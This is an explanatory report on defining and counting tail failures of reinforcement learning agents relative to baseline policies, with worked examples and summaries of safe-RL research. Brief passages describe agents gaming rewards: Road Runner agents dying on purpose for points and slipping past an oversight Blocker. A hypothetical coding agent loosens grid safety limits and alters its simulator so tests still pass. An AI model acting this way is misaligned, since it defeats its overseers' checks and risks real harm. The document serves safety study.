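# Defining and reporting tail failures of reinforcement learning agents relative to baseline policies

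## Episodes, returns and a worked example

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine learning methods for making decisions in sequence. A program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Developers use these methods to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, more recently, language models.

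Evaluators usually judge an agent by its average score. An agent with a high average can still do very badly in a few runs, and if a bad run means a crashed car, those few runs may matter more than the average. These worst runs form the tail of the agent's results. To count tail failures, evaluators have to decide how bad a run must be to count as a failure, and they often base this threshold on what a simpler or more trusted policy achieves on the same task.

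### Policies, episodes and returns

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. It takes in the current situation and produces an action, or a probability for each possible action. It may be a few hand-written instructions or a large neural network. The baseline policy is the one used as the point of comparison.

An episode is one complete run of an agent in its environment, from a starting state to an end or a time limit. A game of chess or a trip through a maze is an episode. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a conversation with a chatbot, whose length can't be determined in advance because it depends on the chatbot's choices and the user's replies. Some tasks, such as controlling an industrial process, have no natural end. To count episodes in these tasks, an evaluator has to impose a time limit, which then affects every total.

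The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode. If an episode has T steps and the agent receives reward r₀ at the first step, r₁ at the next and so on, the return is

G = r₀ + r₁ + … + r₍T₋₁₎.

In cliff walking, a standard teaching example, the agent crosses a grid from a start square to a goal square, and a cliff runs along the shortest route. Each ordinary move has a reward of −1. A step over the edge has a reward of −100 and puts the agent back at the start. An episode of 20 moves without a fall has a return of −20. If one of the 20 moves is a fall, the return is 19 × (−1) − 100 = −119. An episode of 119 moves without a fall also has a return of −119, so the return alone shows how badly an episode went but not what happened in it.

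Many algorithms use a discounted return, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. For γ = 0.99, *Reinforcement Learning* gives the value of a reward of 1 as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end and encourages the agent to reach its goal sooner, but it also makes failures late in a long episode count for little. With the same γ, a penalty of −100 that arrives after 300 steps lowers the discounted return by only about 5. In this report, "return" without qualification therefore means the undiscounted sum.

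### The distribution of returns

Two runs of the same policy often produce different returns. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes this to randomness in the environment and in the policy itself. In cliff walking, for example, an agent whose policy makes a random move one time in ten will sometimes step off the cliff even though it has learned where the edge is.

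Training the same algorithm twice can also produce two policies of different quality. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, distinguish this variation between training runs from variation among repeated runs of one trained policy. A failure rate for a single policy covers only the repeated runs, so it doesn't measure how often the training method would produce a worse policy.

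A policy's distribution of returns consists of its possible returns and how often each occurs. Reinforcement learning has traditionally reduced this distribution to its mean. In the lecture slides *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare (2023) quotes the mathematician Richard Bellman, who wrote in 1957 that people "fairly unanimously" accepted some average of the possible outcomes as the measure of a policy's value. Murphy's survey still describes the agent's goal as maximizing the expected sum of rewards.

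In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Bellemare, Dabney and Munos studied the random return itself. Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland (2023) treat total reward as a probability distribution throughout their textbook. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) study agents that optimise features of this distribution other than the mean, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over the worst x% of episodes, for a stated x.

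This matters because a good average does not seem to come reliably with a good tail. Chan and colleagues compared five algorithms on simulated control tasks and four on 60 Atari games. In both sets, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. The reliability measures cover training as well as finished policies, so this result is not only about bad episodes.

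### Chance and ignorance

An agent can be unsure of its next return for two reasons, which *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) explains with a die. Someone about to roll a fair die doesn't know which number will come up, and studying the die for longer won't change that. This uncertainty comes from chance and is called aleatoric. Someone with an unfamiliar die may also not know whether it is fair. This uncertainty comes from ignorance and is called epistemic, and rolling the die more reduces it.

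Chance and ignorance are easy to confuse because both are represented as probability distributions. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) distinguishes them by what the distribution is over. A distribution over returns captures chance, while a distribution over values, which are expected returns, captures ignorance. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a coin, where one may want both a belief about the probability of heads and a forecast of how the flips will fall. Neither is a good substitute for the other. An agent that has driven for years in dry weather may have an excellent estimate of how its returns vary on dry roads, but that estimate contains no information about snow.

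An evaluator who looks at finished episodes sees only their returns. A return of −100 may come from bad luck in a situation the agent had mastered, or from a confident mistake in one it had never encountered, and the two need different fixes.

### What a cautious agent does

A cautious agent gives up some expected reward to avoid bad outcomes, especially in unfamiliar situations. Mohammedalamen and colleagues illustrated this with a small task in which an agent sees an image of a handwritten digit and picks one of eleven actions. Ten of the actions each name a digit, and the correct one earns +1 while the others earn 0. The eleventh represents asking for help and always earns +0.25. After training, the researchers showed the agent pictures of clothing. A conventional agent, which acts on its single best guess about the rewards, asked for help less than 2% of the time. It had no way to detect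 that the clothing was unlike anything in its training.

Their cautious agent starts from many neural networks, each trained separately to predict the rewards. The networks' predictions are similar for digits but differ for boots, and this difference serves as a measure of ignorance. The algorithm repeatedly draws N networks and improves the policy against the k under which it does worst. With k = 1 and N = 20, the most cautious setting, the agent asked for help on 89% of the clothing images when the researchers optimised it for one image at a time, and on 29% when a single policy had to cover all the clothing images. On ordinary digits it asked for help at most about 2% of the time and classified nearly all of them correctly, so in this task caution reduced performance very little where the agent was competent.

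The same researchers also tried a driving game. The car earns 1 point for each space it moves forward and loses points equal to twice its current speed when it hits an obstacle. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road, but in the test they also appeared on the road. The conventional agents drove at full speed almost all the time. The cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles.

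Mohammedalamen and colleagues deliberately defined no rewards for the unfamiliar situations, so their results describe the agent's behaviour but include no returns from which to count failures. They also warn that planning for the worst is not the same as caution. When they trained the networks on only 1% of the digit images, the networks had not yet learned that asking for help reliably yields a reward, and planning for the worst no longer led the agent to ask.

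The more recent *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives the agent an outside mentor, a trusted human or policy to which it can hand over control. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes they could be as low as −L, where L is large. After long experience of rewards near 1, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and, as far as it can tell, a great deal to lose. The mentor acts in the agent's place whenever the agent predicts a value of −1 or below for its own best plan.

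This rule can be sensitive to small probabilities of disaster. Suppose L is 100 and the agent believes that its best plan leads either to a permanent reward of 1 or, with probability p, to a permanent reward of −100. Its predicted value is (1 − p) − 100p, which reaches −1 when p is just under 2%, so the agent hands over if it thinks disaster has a 2% chance.

The mentor also takes over at random moments, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from the mentor's actions. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, and that its own reward-seeking policy never causes a simple kind of event before a mentor has caused it. The theorems apply to an idealised agent that no computer can run exactly. They don't give a failure rate for a practical version, which has to be measured by running episodes and counting failures.

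### Three policies, 1,000 episodes each

In this invented example, an evaluator runs three policies on the same task for 1,000 episodes each: a simple, well-understood baseline policy, an ordinary agent trained to maximize expected return, and a cautious agent. Real returns usually take many values, but the example uses only a few so that readers can check the sums by hand.

| Return of the episode | Baseline policy (episodes) | Ordinary agent (episodes) | Cautious agent (episodes) |
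|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 950 | 0 |
| 75 | 0 | 0 | 970 |
| 60 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| 20 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| −100 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| **Mean return** | **57.7** | **93.6** | **73.67** |

Each mean is the total of the returns divided by 1,000. For the ordinary agent, the total is 950 × 100 + 30 × 20 − 20 × 100 = 93,600, so its mean is 93.6.

The example also includes a policy that does nothing and gets a return of 0 in every episode. It is useless for the task but never does harm. A negative return, such as −100, therefore means that the evaluator would have done better to leave the agent switched off for that episode.

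The ordinary agent's mean return is almost 20 points higher than the cautious agent's, and both beat the baseline. The order is the same for the median of the 1,000 returns, which is 100 for the ordinary agent, 75 for the cautious agent and 60 for the baseline.

Comparing only the worst episodes gives a different result. The baseline's return never falls below 10, which is still better than doing nothing. Both agents have a worst return of −100, but the ordinary agent gets it in 20 episodes and the cautious agent in only 2, a difference this comparison misses. The cautious agent also beats the baseline's usual return of 60 slightly more often, in 970 episodes compared with 950 for the ordinary agent.

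The episodes in between are harder to classify. A return of 40 is poor for the cautious agent, but the baseline, which the evaluator trusts, gets exactly that in 90 of 1,000 episodes. The ordinary agent's 30 episodes with a return of 20 are worse than nearly all of the baseline's episodes but still better than doing nothing. The failure threshold, the return below which an evaluator counts an episode as a failure, determines whether these 30 episodes are counted with those at −100.

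## What counts as a failure

An evaluator can count an episode as a failure if its return falls below a threshold, or if a particular event such as a crash occurs, regardless of the return. The two criteria often give different sets of failures.

### Two definitions

An event failure is a named occurrence during an episode, such as a crash, a forbidden action or a cost over budget. The evaluator lists the events in advance and gives each episode an indicator, a number that is either 1 or 0:

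E = 1 if a listed event occurs at any step, and E = 0 otherwise.

A return failure is a total reward below a line. If G is the episode's return and τ is the failure threshold, then

R = 1 if G < τ, and R = 0 otherwise.

Averaging either indicator over many episodes gives a failure frequency. An episode with three crashes still has E = 1, so this frequency can be lower than the average number of crashes per episode.

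An episode can also fail by exceeding a cost budget. Many safety researchers have the environment issue a cost, separate from the reward, at each step where something unsafe happens. If C is the sum of these costs over an episode and d is the budget, the episode fails (E = 1) when C > d. With d = 0, a single unsafe step is enough. Like a return failure, this applies a threshold to a total, but C contains only harm, so good work elsewhere in the episode can't offset it.

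### Early counts in games and simulated robots

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) counted an action as catastrophic if the human overseer considered it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Driving too slowly would count as poor performance rather than a catastrophe, unlike hitting a pedestrian.

For about four and a half hours, a human watched an agent learn an Atari game, blocked each catastrophic action and substituted a safe one. The agent also received a penalty for each attempt. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions and take over. Nothing an agent does in an Atari game causes real harm, so the researchers had to choose what to count as a catastrophe. They chose moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space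 Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and their death rate in Road Runner fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

Saunders and colleagues also found that the overseen agent in Pong attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode, or about one every 83 episodes. The Blocker stopped these attempts, so the rate estimates what the agent would have done without it. When the researchers switched off learning, the rate fell to 0.003, and it fell to 0 when the agent also always chose its most probable action. They concluded that the agent kept forgetting how bad the penalty was as it trained on newer experience. The 0.012 figure therefore describes an agent that is still learning, and the rate for a finished policy could be much lower.

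In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used failure labels from the environment, which returns 1 when the agent has failed and 0 otherwise. In their five simulated tasks, a robot arm fails if it topples the block it is pushing or, in another task, pushes the block out of a marked area. A four-legged robot fails if it falls, and the agent in two navigation tasks fails if it spends too long in traps. Each episode has at most one failure because a failure ends it, so the average number of failures per episode equals the probability of failure. The two could differ if episodes continued after a failure.

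Bharadhwaj and colleagues train a second network, the safety critic, to estimate how likely each action is to lead to failure, and deliberately bias the estimate upwards. The agent draws actions from its policy until it finds one whose estimated risk is below a limit. If 100 draws produce none, it takes the drawn action with the lowest estimated risk. They report up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods, with comparable or better task reward. Some failures remained even when they set the permitted probability of failure to 0, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

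They counted these failures during training, both as an average per episode and as a running total. This is the right count for a robot that learns in the real world, where each fall can break something, but it doesn't measure how often the final policy fails.

### What recent benchmarks count

Several recent benchmarks judge a policy by its average cost. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces eight simulated robot tasks in which the agent incurs costs for things like hitting an obstacle, exceeding a speed limit or stepping into a hazard zone. It calls a policy safe if its average cost per episode, over 128 evaluation episodes, stays below 25. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows a similar rule for DSRL, a collection of datasets for safe reinforcement learning. A policy's cost divided by the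 cost limit must average at most 1.

An average can hide a few terrible episodes. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 120 of its 128 episodes and a cost of 300 in the other 8. Its average cost is 18.75, so it passes a limit of 25, while a policy with a cost of 26 in every episode fails. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that its own definition, which limits expected cost, doesn't guarantee that every run stays within the limit.

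Other researchers count episodes. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) marks an episode as a violation if the agents incur a positive safety penalty at any point, and uses 100 episodes by default. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) report a "safety probability", the share of episodes with zero cost, which is 1 minus the event failure frequency for d = 0. The choice of measure matters. On one navigation task, their method had an average cost of 18, within the common limit of 25, but about a third of its episodes contained a violation.

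Wagner and colleagues also report a "safe reward", which sets the return of every episode with a violation to 0 before averaging. This penalizes a violation only if the episode's return is positive. If an agent violates a constraint in an episode with a return of −2, replacing that return with 0 raises its average.

*Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that reach a goal and then collide or fall over. It reports the share of episodes in which the robot reaches its goal at least once, and the average number of steps it survives. A robot that falls right after arriving does well on the first measure but poorly on the second. Neither measure gives the frequency of failure. With a limit of 1,000 steps, an average survival of about 500 could mean that every episode fails halfway through, or that half fail almost immediately and the rest never do.

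### Where the definitions disagree

A hypothetical warehouse robot earns 10 points for each parcel it delivers, up to ten parcels per episode, and loses points for collisions. The evaluator lists three events: knocking a person over, blocking a fire exit, and losing more than 50 points in a single collision. The failure threshold is 40 points. The numbers are illustrative.

| What happens in the episode | Return | E | R |
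|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers ten parcels but knocks a person over (−30) | 70 | 1 | 0 |
| Delivers two parcels before a power cut ends the episode | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Delivers ten parcels but blocks a fire exit, which has no penalty | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Delivers ten parcels but scrapes two shelves (−35 each) | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Drives into a flooded aisle, for which nobody defined rewards | undefined | 0 | undefined |

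The robot that knocks someone over scores well because its deliveries outweigh the penalty. In Road Runner, agents even learned to raise their score by dying at a precise moment on the first level, which sent them back to repeat part of it and earn more points than they would on the second level. Defining failure as a score below some threshold would miss these deaths. In a comparison run without blocking, Saunders and colleagues made the penalty for a catastrophe larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode of Pong or Road Runner. They couldn't do this in Space Invaders because the learning algorithm they used there reduced every reward to +1 or −1.

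The power cut harmed nobody, but it stopped the robot from collecting more reward. Similarly, some simulated tasks in CRAX give the robot a bonus for every step it stays upright, so anything that ends the episode early lowers the return. For most robots in the benchmark, an early end means a fall, but for a simple ball-shaped agent it mainly means that the ball has flown off the ground. Where each step has a negative reward, ending early raises the return. A cliff-walking episode that ends after 5 safe moves has a return of −5, which is higher than the −20 of an agent that takes 20 moves to reach the goal.

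Evaluators need to record why each episode ended. Li and colleagues, for instance, treat a fall or collision as a failure but an episode that runs out of time as survival. An episode is harder to classify when an operator stops the robot, because the robot may have been about to hit someone.

When the reward omits a harm, as with the fire exit, no threshold on returns can reliably detect it. Ordinary Pong has no penalty for a paddle near the bottom of the screen, so the score does not directly measure the catastrophe the researchers stipulated. CRAX separates costs from rewards by design. Tomilin and colleagues show one navigation episode in which an agent trained only on reward cut straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. An agent trained to limit its costs went around most of the hazards and reached 31, so it looks slightly worse by reward alone.

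Together, the two shelf scrapes lower the return by 70 points. A single 70-point collision would be on the evaluator's list, but neither scrape is. The return is the same in both cases because it is a sum. Adding up damage makes sense for repair bills, but not for injuries, since two bruises are not equivalent to a broken leg.

An event can also build up over time. In the navigation tasks of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, a health counter falls with every step the agent spends in a trap, and the agent dies when the counter reaches 0. In CRAX's navigation tasks, the cost of being in a round hazard rises in proportion to the agent's depth, so two steps halfway to the centre cost as much as one step at the centre. In one of its walking tasks, the cost rises with the square of the depth, so two steps at half depth cost half as much as one at full depth (2 × ½² = ½).

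R is undefined in the flooded aisle, and entering it as 0 would wrongly count the episode as a success. The driving test by Mohammedalamen and colleagues had the same gap, though they could still count how many obstacles the car hit. Event lists have gaps too. This one doesn't include flooding, so E = 0 until someone reviews the episode and decides whether to add flooding to the list.

Automatic labels can also fail in unfamiliar situations. After 16 million frames of Road Runner, an agent found that it could wait in the top right corner for its pursuer to kill it. This position looked unlike most others in the game, which is presumably why an early version of the Blocker didn't stop the agent from waiting there. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. An evaluator who counted failures using that Blocker's labels would have missed these deaths.

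### When a low return is evidence of harm

Let H be the highest return that an episode with harm can reach, and L the lowest return of a harmless episode. A threshold τ picks out exactly the harmful episodes if

H < τ ≤ L.

The warehouse robot doesn't meet this condition, since a harmful episode can reach 100 and a harmless one can drop to 20. Cliff walking without a time limit doesn't meet it either, because a fall and a long safe walk can both give −119. Cliff walking does meet it with a time limit of 100 moves. A safe episode then scores at least −100, while an episode with a fall scores at most −101, because it contains at least one other move. With τ = −100, an episode is a return failure exactly when it includes a fall.

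In most tasks, returns don't separate harmful from harmless episodes this cleanly, so the rarity of harm also matters. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 episodes involve harm and 18 of these fall below the threshold. Of the 980 harmless episodes, 5% also fall below it, for example because of technical faults. That adds 49 low returns, for a total of 67, of which only 27% involve harm. A low return is then a good reason to watch the recording, but it doesn't prove that harm occurred.

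In some tasks, a low return is itself the harm. If a trading program's reward is its profit in dollars, a return of −100,000 needs no event label. A label is necessary when the reward omits a harm or when other rewards can offset it, as is probably true of most injuries to people. The return is still useful alongside event labels, because a very low return can lead an evaluator to a problem that nobody thought to label.

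### Tiers of severity

A single threshold treats every failure as equally bad. In the worked example with three policies, a threshold of 30 gives the ordinary agent 50 failures: 30 episodes with a return of 20 and 20 episodes with a return of −100. An agent whose 50 failures all had a return of 20 would have the same count, though few evaluators would consider the two agents equally dangerous. Lowering the threshold to 0 separates them, but the episodes with a return of 20 then no longer count as failures.

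Two thresholds preserve both pieces of information. With a higher threshold τ₁ for major failures and a lower threshold τ₂ for catastrophic ones,

major failure = 1 if G < τ₁, and catastrophic failure = 1 if G < τ₂.

Every catastrophic failure is also a major failure. With illustrative thresholds of 30 and 0, the ordinary agent has 50 major failures, 20 of them catastrophic, while the other agent has 50 major failures, none of them catastrophic. Evaluators can also grade events by severity, for example by counting injuries separately from scrapes.

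Researchers disagree about whether any failures are tolerable. Wagner and colleagues distinguish soft constraints, such as wear and tear, from hard ones, where any cost means catastrophe. They accept a positive cost limit for soft constraints but argue that the target for hard ones should be zero, because no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. Their examples of hard constraints include speed and distance limits for self-driving cars in safety-critical zones. Tomilin and colleagues also use driving as an example but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that perfect safety is sometimes impossible because pedestrians are unpredictable and sensors are limited, so the aim becomes minimising unsafe behaviour. They reserve zero tolerance for cases like controlling a nuclear reactor.

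The effect of a zero target also depends on what the costs record. In the CRAX walking task, a foot that grazes the edge of a hazard zone incurs a small cost, and a rule that allows no cost would treat it the same as a foot in the middle of the zone. Tiers avoid this by letting an evaluator demand zero catastrophic failures while tolerating some minor ones.

"Catastrophic" in this sense is a grade on a scale, and a catastrophic failure may be reversible. An Atari agent that loses a life can start again, and Saunders and colleagues point out that researchers don't care if it dies millions of times while learning. A simulated robot that falls is upright again at the start of the next episode, though the same fall could wreck a physical robot. An irreversible failure can also have little effect on the score. If an office assistant program loses 5 points for deleting the only copy of a file,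 its return will barely change, although nobody can get the file back.

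## Which policy serves as the baseline

In the worked example, a return of 20 is better than doing nothing but worse than nearly all of the baseline policy's episodes. Whether it counts as a failure therefore depends on which policy it is compared with. The usual baselines are a random policy, doing nothing, the system now in use, the policy that produced the training data, an expert or mentor, and the same agent without its cautious component.

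### Random behaviour and doing nothing

A random policy picks its actions by chance. Anyone can build one for any task, and an agent that does worse than chance has probably learned something harmful. In many tasks, though, a random policy does so badly that an agent can beat it and still perform poorly.

In CartPole, a standard practice problem, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. *Emergent Models* (2026) describes the usual reward, which is +1 for every step until the pole leans too far or the cart leaves its permitted range. A policy that pushes at random earns about 20 to 25 points on average, while a good agent consistently earns about 500. An agent that drops the pole after 100 steps has failed at the task, even though its return is at least four times the random policy's average.

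A shorter version of CartPole stops after 200 steps. *Balancing a CartPole System with Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, 2020) counts it as solved when the agent averages at least 195 over 100 consecutive episodes. An agent can meet this standard and still do as badly as a random policy, scoring 25, in two of the 100 episodes. If it scores 200 in the other 98, its average is (98 × 200 + 2 × 25) / 100 = 196.5.

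A partly trained policy is a stronger baseline than a random one, but it may still fail in most episodes. The experiments in *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) include a CartPole policy whose training was stopped early and whose average return was 97. If no episode can earn more than 200, the pole or cart must have gone out of bounds in more than half of its episodes.

Doing nothing is a natural baseline when outcomes are acceptable without the agent, since an agent that does worse should have been left off. But it is not always clear what counts as doing nothing. Kumar's CartPole agent can only move left or right, so it can't stay idle. *Ranking Policy Decisions* replaces some of a policy's decisions with a default action, which is either repeating the previous action or taking a random one. Repeating the last steering command keeps a car in its lane on a straight road but not on a bend.

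The time limit can also change the result. In cliff walking, an agent that stays at the start loses 1 point per move until the episode ends. With a limit of 100 moves, it gets −100, and every episode with a fall scores lower. With a limit of 200 moves, it gets −200, so an agent that falls during a 20-move trip and gets −119 scores higher than the one that stayed at the start.

### Catastrophe relative to an uninformed policy

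In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat random behaviour as useless but harmless. They define a catastrophe as performance well below that of random behaviour, and they think causing one requires a very capable agent.

Marklund and colleagues model a designer, an agent and an environment. If the agent follows policy π, the environment produces outcome o with probability ρ\*(o | π). The designer's true preferences give each outcome a reward r\*(o) between −1 and 1. The agent doesn't have access to r\*, so it maximizes a proxy reward r̂, such as a reward model fitted to human feedback. Since nobody knows ρ\* or r\* in advance, they treat both as random, and the values they calculate are averages over the possibilities.

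An uninformed policy contains no information about ρ\* or r\*. A neural network with random weights is an example. The contemporary value is the best expected reward that such a policy can achieve:

V₀ = sup_π E[ Σₒ ρ\*(o | π) r\*(o) ].

Here sup is the smallest number that no policy's value exceeds, in effect the maximum. Marklund and colleagues think of V₀ as the designer's starting point before anyone deploys an AI. The average over possible environments and preferences is essential, because if there were only one possibility for each, V₀ would be the value of the best policy.

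The second quantity describes an agent that understands the environment perfectly but pursues an unrelated goal. An uninformed reward function contains no information about ρ\* or r\*, like a reward model with random weights that nobody has trained. Suppose a capable agent maximizes such a function, and let Ō be the outcome under the uninformed function that gives the best true reward on average. The primordial value and variance are

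V̄ = E[r\*(Ō)] and σ̄² = Var[r\*(Ō)].

The safety threshold V† lies between the two levels:

V̄ + σ̄/2 ≤ V† ≤ V₀.

An agent with policy π̂ has the value V̂ = E[ Σₒ ρ\*(o | π̂) r\*(o) ], and its performance is catastrophic if V̂ is below the threshold V†. With illustrative values of V̄ = 0.02, σ̄ = 0.06 and V₀ = 0.6, V† can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.6. The performance of an agent with a value of 0.4 is therefore catastrophic if V† = 0.5 but not if V† = 0.3, and the definition allows either threshold.

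*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) replaces the free choice of a threshold with a degree η between 0 and 1. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ ηV^⊥ + (1 − η)V^∅,

where V^∅ is a baseline value and V^⊥ is a lower "orthogonal" value, which appears to correspond to the primordial one. With η = 0, anything that fails to beat the baseline qualifies. With η = 1, only performance at or below the orthogonal value does. The definition is meaningful only if V^∅ is higher than V^⊥.

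Marklund and colleagues explain why an uninformed policy could do so much better than a capable agent with an unrelated goal. A humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world to produce the highest-scoring images, which might make the world unrecognizable to people.

The paper's more practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The contemporary value is what results if the agent does nothing and the utility keeps running the grid as it does now. An agent that acts at random would struggle to get a code change accepted. A capable agent that earns reward for preventing outages and passing simulation tests could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then modify the simulator so the tests still pass. Outages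 would become rarer for a while, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout would rise.

The threshold also enters their main theorem, which concerns how much information about r\* the proxy reward must contain for the agent to avoid catastrophe. In bits, the theorem requires

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ D / p.

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin with probability V† of heads and one with probability V̄ + σ̄/2. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. With the illustrative numbers above and V† = 0.3, D is about 0.47. If p is one in a million, the designer has to supply at least 470,000 bits. Raising V† to 0.6 increases this minimum to about 1.65 million bits, and lowering V† to 0.05 reduces the minimum to zero.

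These totals are small by computing standards, but Marklund and colleagues expect far larger ones, since a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes to describe and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of another, which is unrealistic. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a less capable agent can exceed V₀ with very little information, if it stays close enough to the best uninformed policies and some of these turn out better than others.

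This definition uses only expected value. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.8 with probability 95% and the worst possible reward, −1, with probability 5%. Its value is 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.71, which is above V₀ in the example, so its performance is not catastrophic under any permitted threshold, even though 5% of its runs go as badly as possible. An evaluator who wants to count bad episodes can't use V† as a failure threshold without changing its meaning.

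The assumption that random behaviour is harmless also fails in many standard tasks. The energy grid keeps running because people already operate it, but a pole on a cart needs constant correction. A random CartPole policy scores about 0.04 to 0.05 on a scale where 500 points equal 1, so another policy could hardly do worse. A car with random steering would be worse still, because its failures would hurt people. Whether the fallen robot is harmless is also a matter of judgement. Marklund and colleagues use it as an example of harmless incompetence, while Bharadhwaj and colleagues count a fall by their four-legged robot as a failure.

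### The system now in use and the policy behind the data

An organisation that already has a working system will want to know whether a replacement would make things worse. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) describe a company, hospital or investor with data from its current strategy. Managers usually won't deploy a new policy without some assurance that it performs at least as well. Petrik and colleagues call a policy safe if its expected discounted return is no lower than that of the baseline, here the current strategy. By this definition, a replacement for a dangerous system is safe even if it is only slightly less dangerous.

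The performance of the current system may also be uncertain. Suppose a shop's stock policy earns between 50 and 60 depending on demand, which nobody knows exactly, and a new policy would earn 2 more at every level of demand. A common test compares the new policy's lowest plausible result, 52, with the old policy's highest, 60, and rejects the new policy. The same test would reject the old policy if it were compared with itself, because 50 is less than 60. Petrik and colleagues instead compare the two policies at the same level of demand and take the smallest difference across all levels, which is 2, so the new policy passes. Finding the best policy by this criterion is computationally hard in general, so their practical algorithm assumes that the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly, on the grounds that the baseline usually produced most of the data.

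In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns only from recorded episodes and can't test actions itself. The policy that produced the recordings is called the behaviour policy. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) uses it as the baseline. The behaviour policy may be the system in use, but a dataset can also contain episodes from old versions, experiments or deliberately poor behaviour. According to *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), safe episodes make up only 9% to 52% of the data in the safety benchmarks it uses. A policy that violates the safety limit in 40% of its episodes would be safer than the baseline for every one of these datasets, but few people would want to deploy it.

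Sometimes the data record the baseline's actions but not the policy that produced them. A hospital, for example, may know which treatments its doctors gave without being able to write down their policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates the policy from the data. In the simplest version, an action taken 30 of the 100 times a situation occurs in the data gets a probability of 30%. If a situation never occurs in the data, all actions get the same probability.

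Simão and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the baseline in a simulated helicopter task. The real baseline, which produced the training data, had an average return of 2.27. The imitations averaged 1.47 when trained on datasets of 3,000 recorded steps and 1.88 when trained on datasets of 10,000. An evaluator who used the weaker imitations as the baseline would count a policy with a return of 1.6 as an improvement, although it is worse than the real baseline. They avoided this by scoring new policies against the real baseline, even when the algorithm had access only to the imitation.

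### Safe policy improvement

Safe policy improvement turns the comparison with a baseline into a probabilistic guarantee. An algorithm receives a dataset that the baseline policy π_b produced and returns a new policy π. In the formulation of Simão and colleagues, the algorithm has to satisfy

P( ρ(π, M\*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M\*) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ρ(π, M\*) is the expected discounted return of π in the true environment M\*, ζ is the acceptable loss, and δ is the permitted risk of a larger loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is at most ζ below the baseline's.

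This probability is over datasets. If the baseline produced many separate datasets and the algorithm trained a new policy on each, then with δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0, about 95% or more of these policies would need an expected return at least as high as the baseline's. The criterion doesn't limit how much any single policy's returns vary between episodes.

If we treat the worked example's mean returns, 93.6 for the ordinary agent and 57.7 for the baseline, as exact expected returns without discounting, an algorithm that produced this agent from every dataset would meet the criterion for ζ = 0 and any δ. Yet 2% of the agent's episodes would end at −100, which never happens with the baseline. An agent that failed more often could also pass. If its return is −100 in a share q of episodes and 100 in the rest, its mean is 100 − 200q, which stays above 57.7 until q reaches about 21%.

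The best-known algorithm is SPIBB, from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017). If an action occurs fewer than N times in a given situation in the data, the new policy takes it with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability goes to whichever other action has the highest estimated value. Suppose the baseline chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they occur 40, 25 and 3 times in the data, and N is 7. The third action keeps its probability of 0.2, and whichever of the other two has the higher estimated value gets 0.8.

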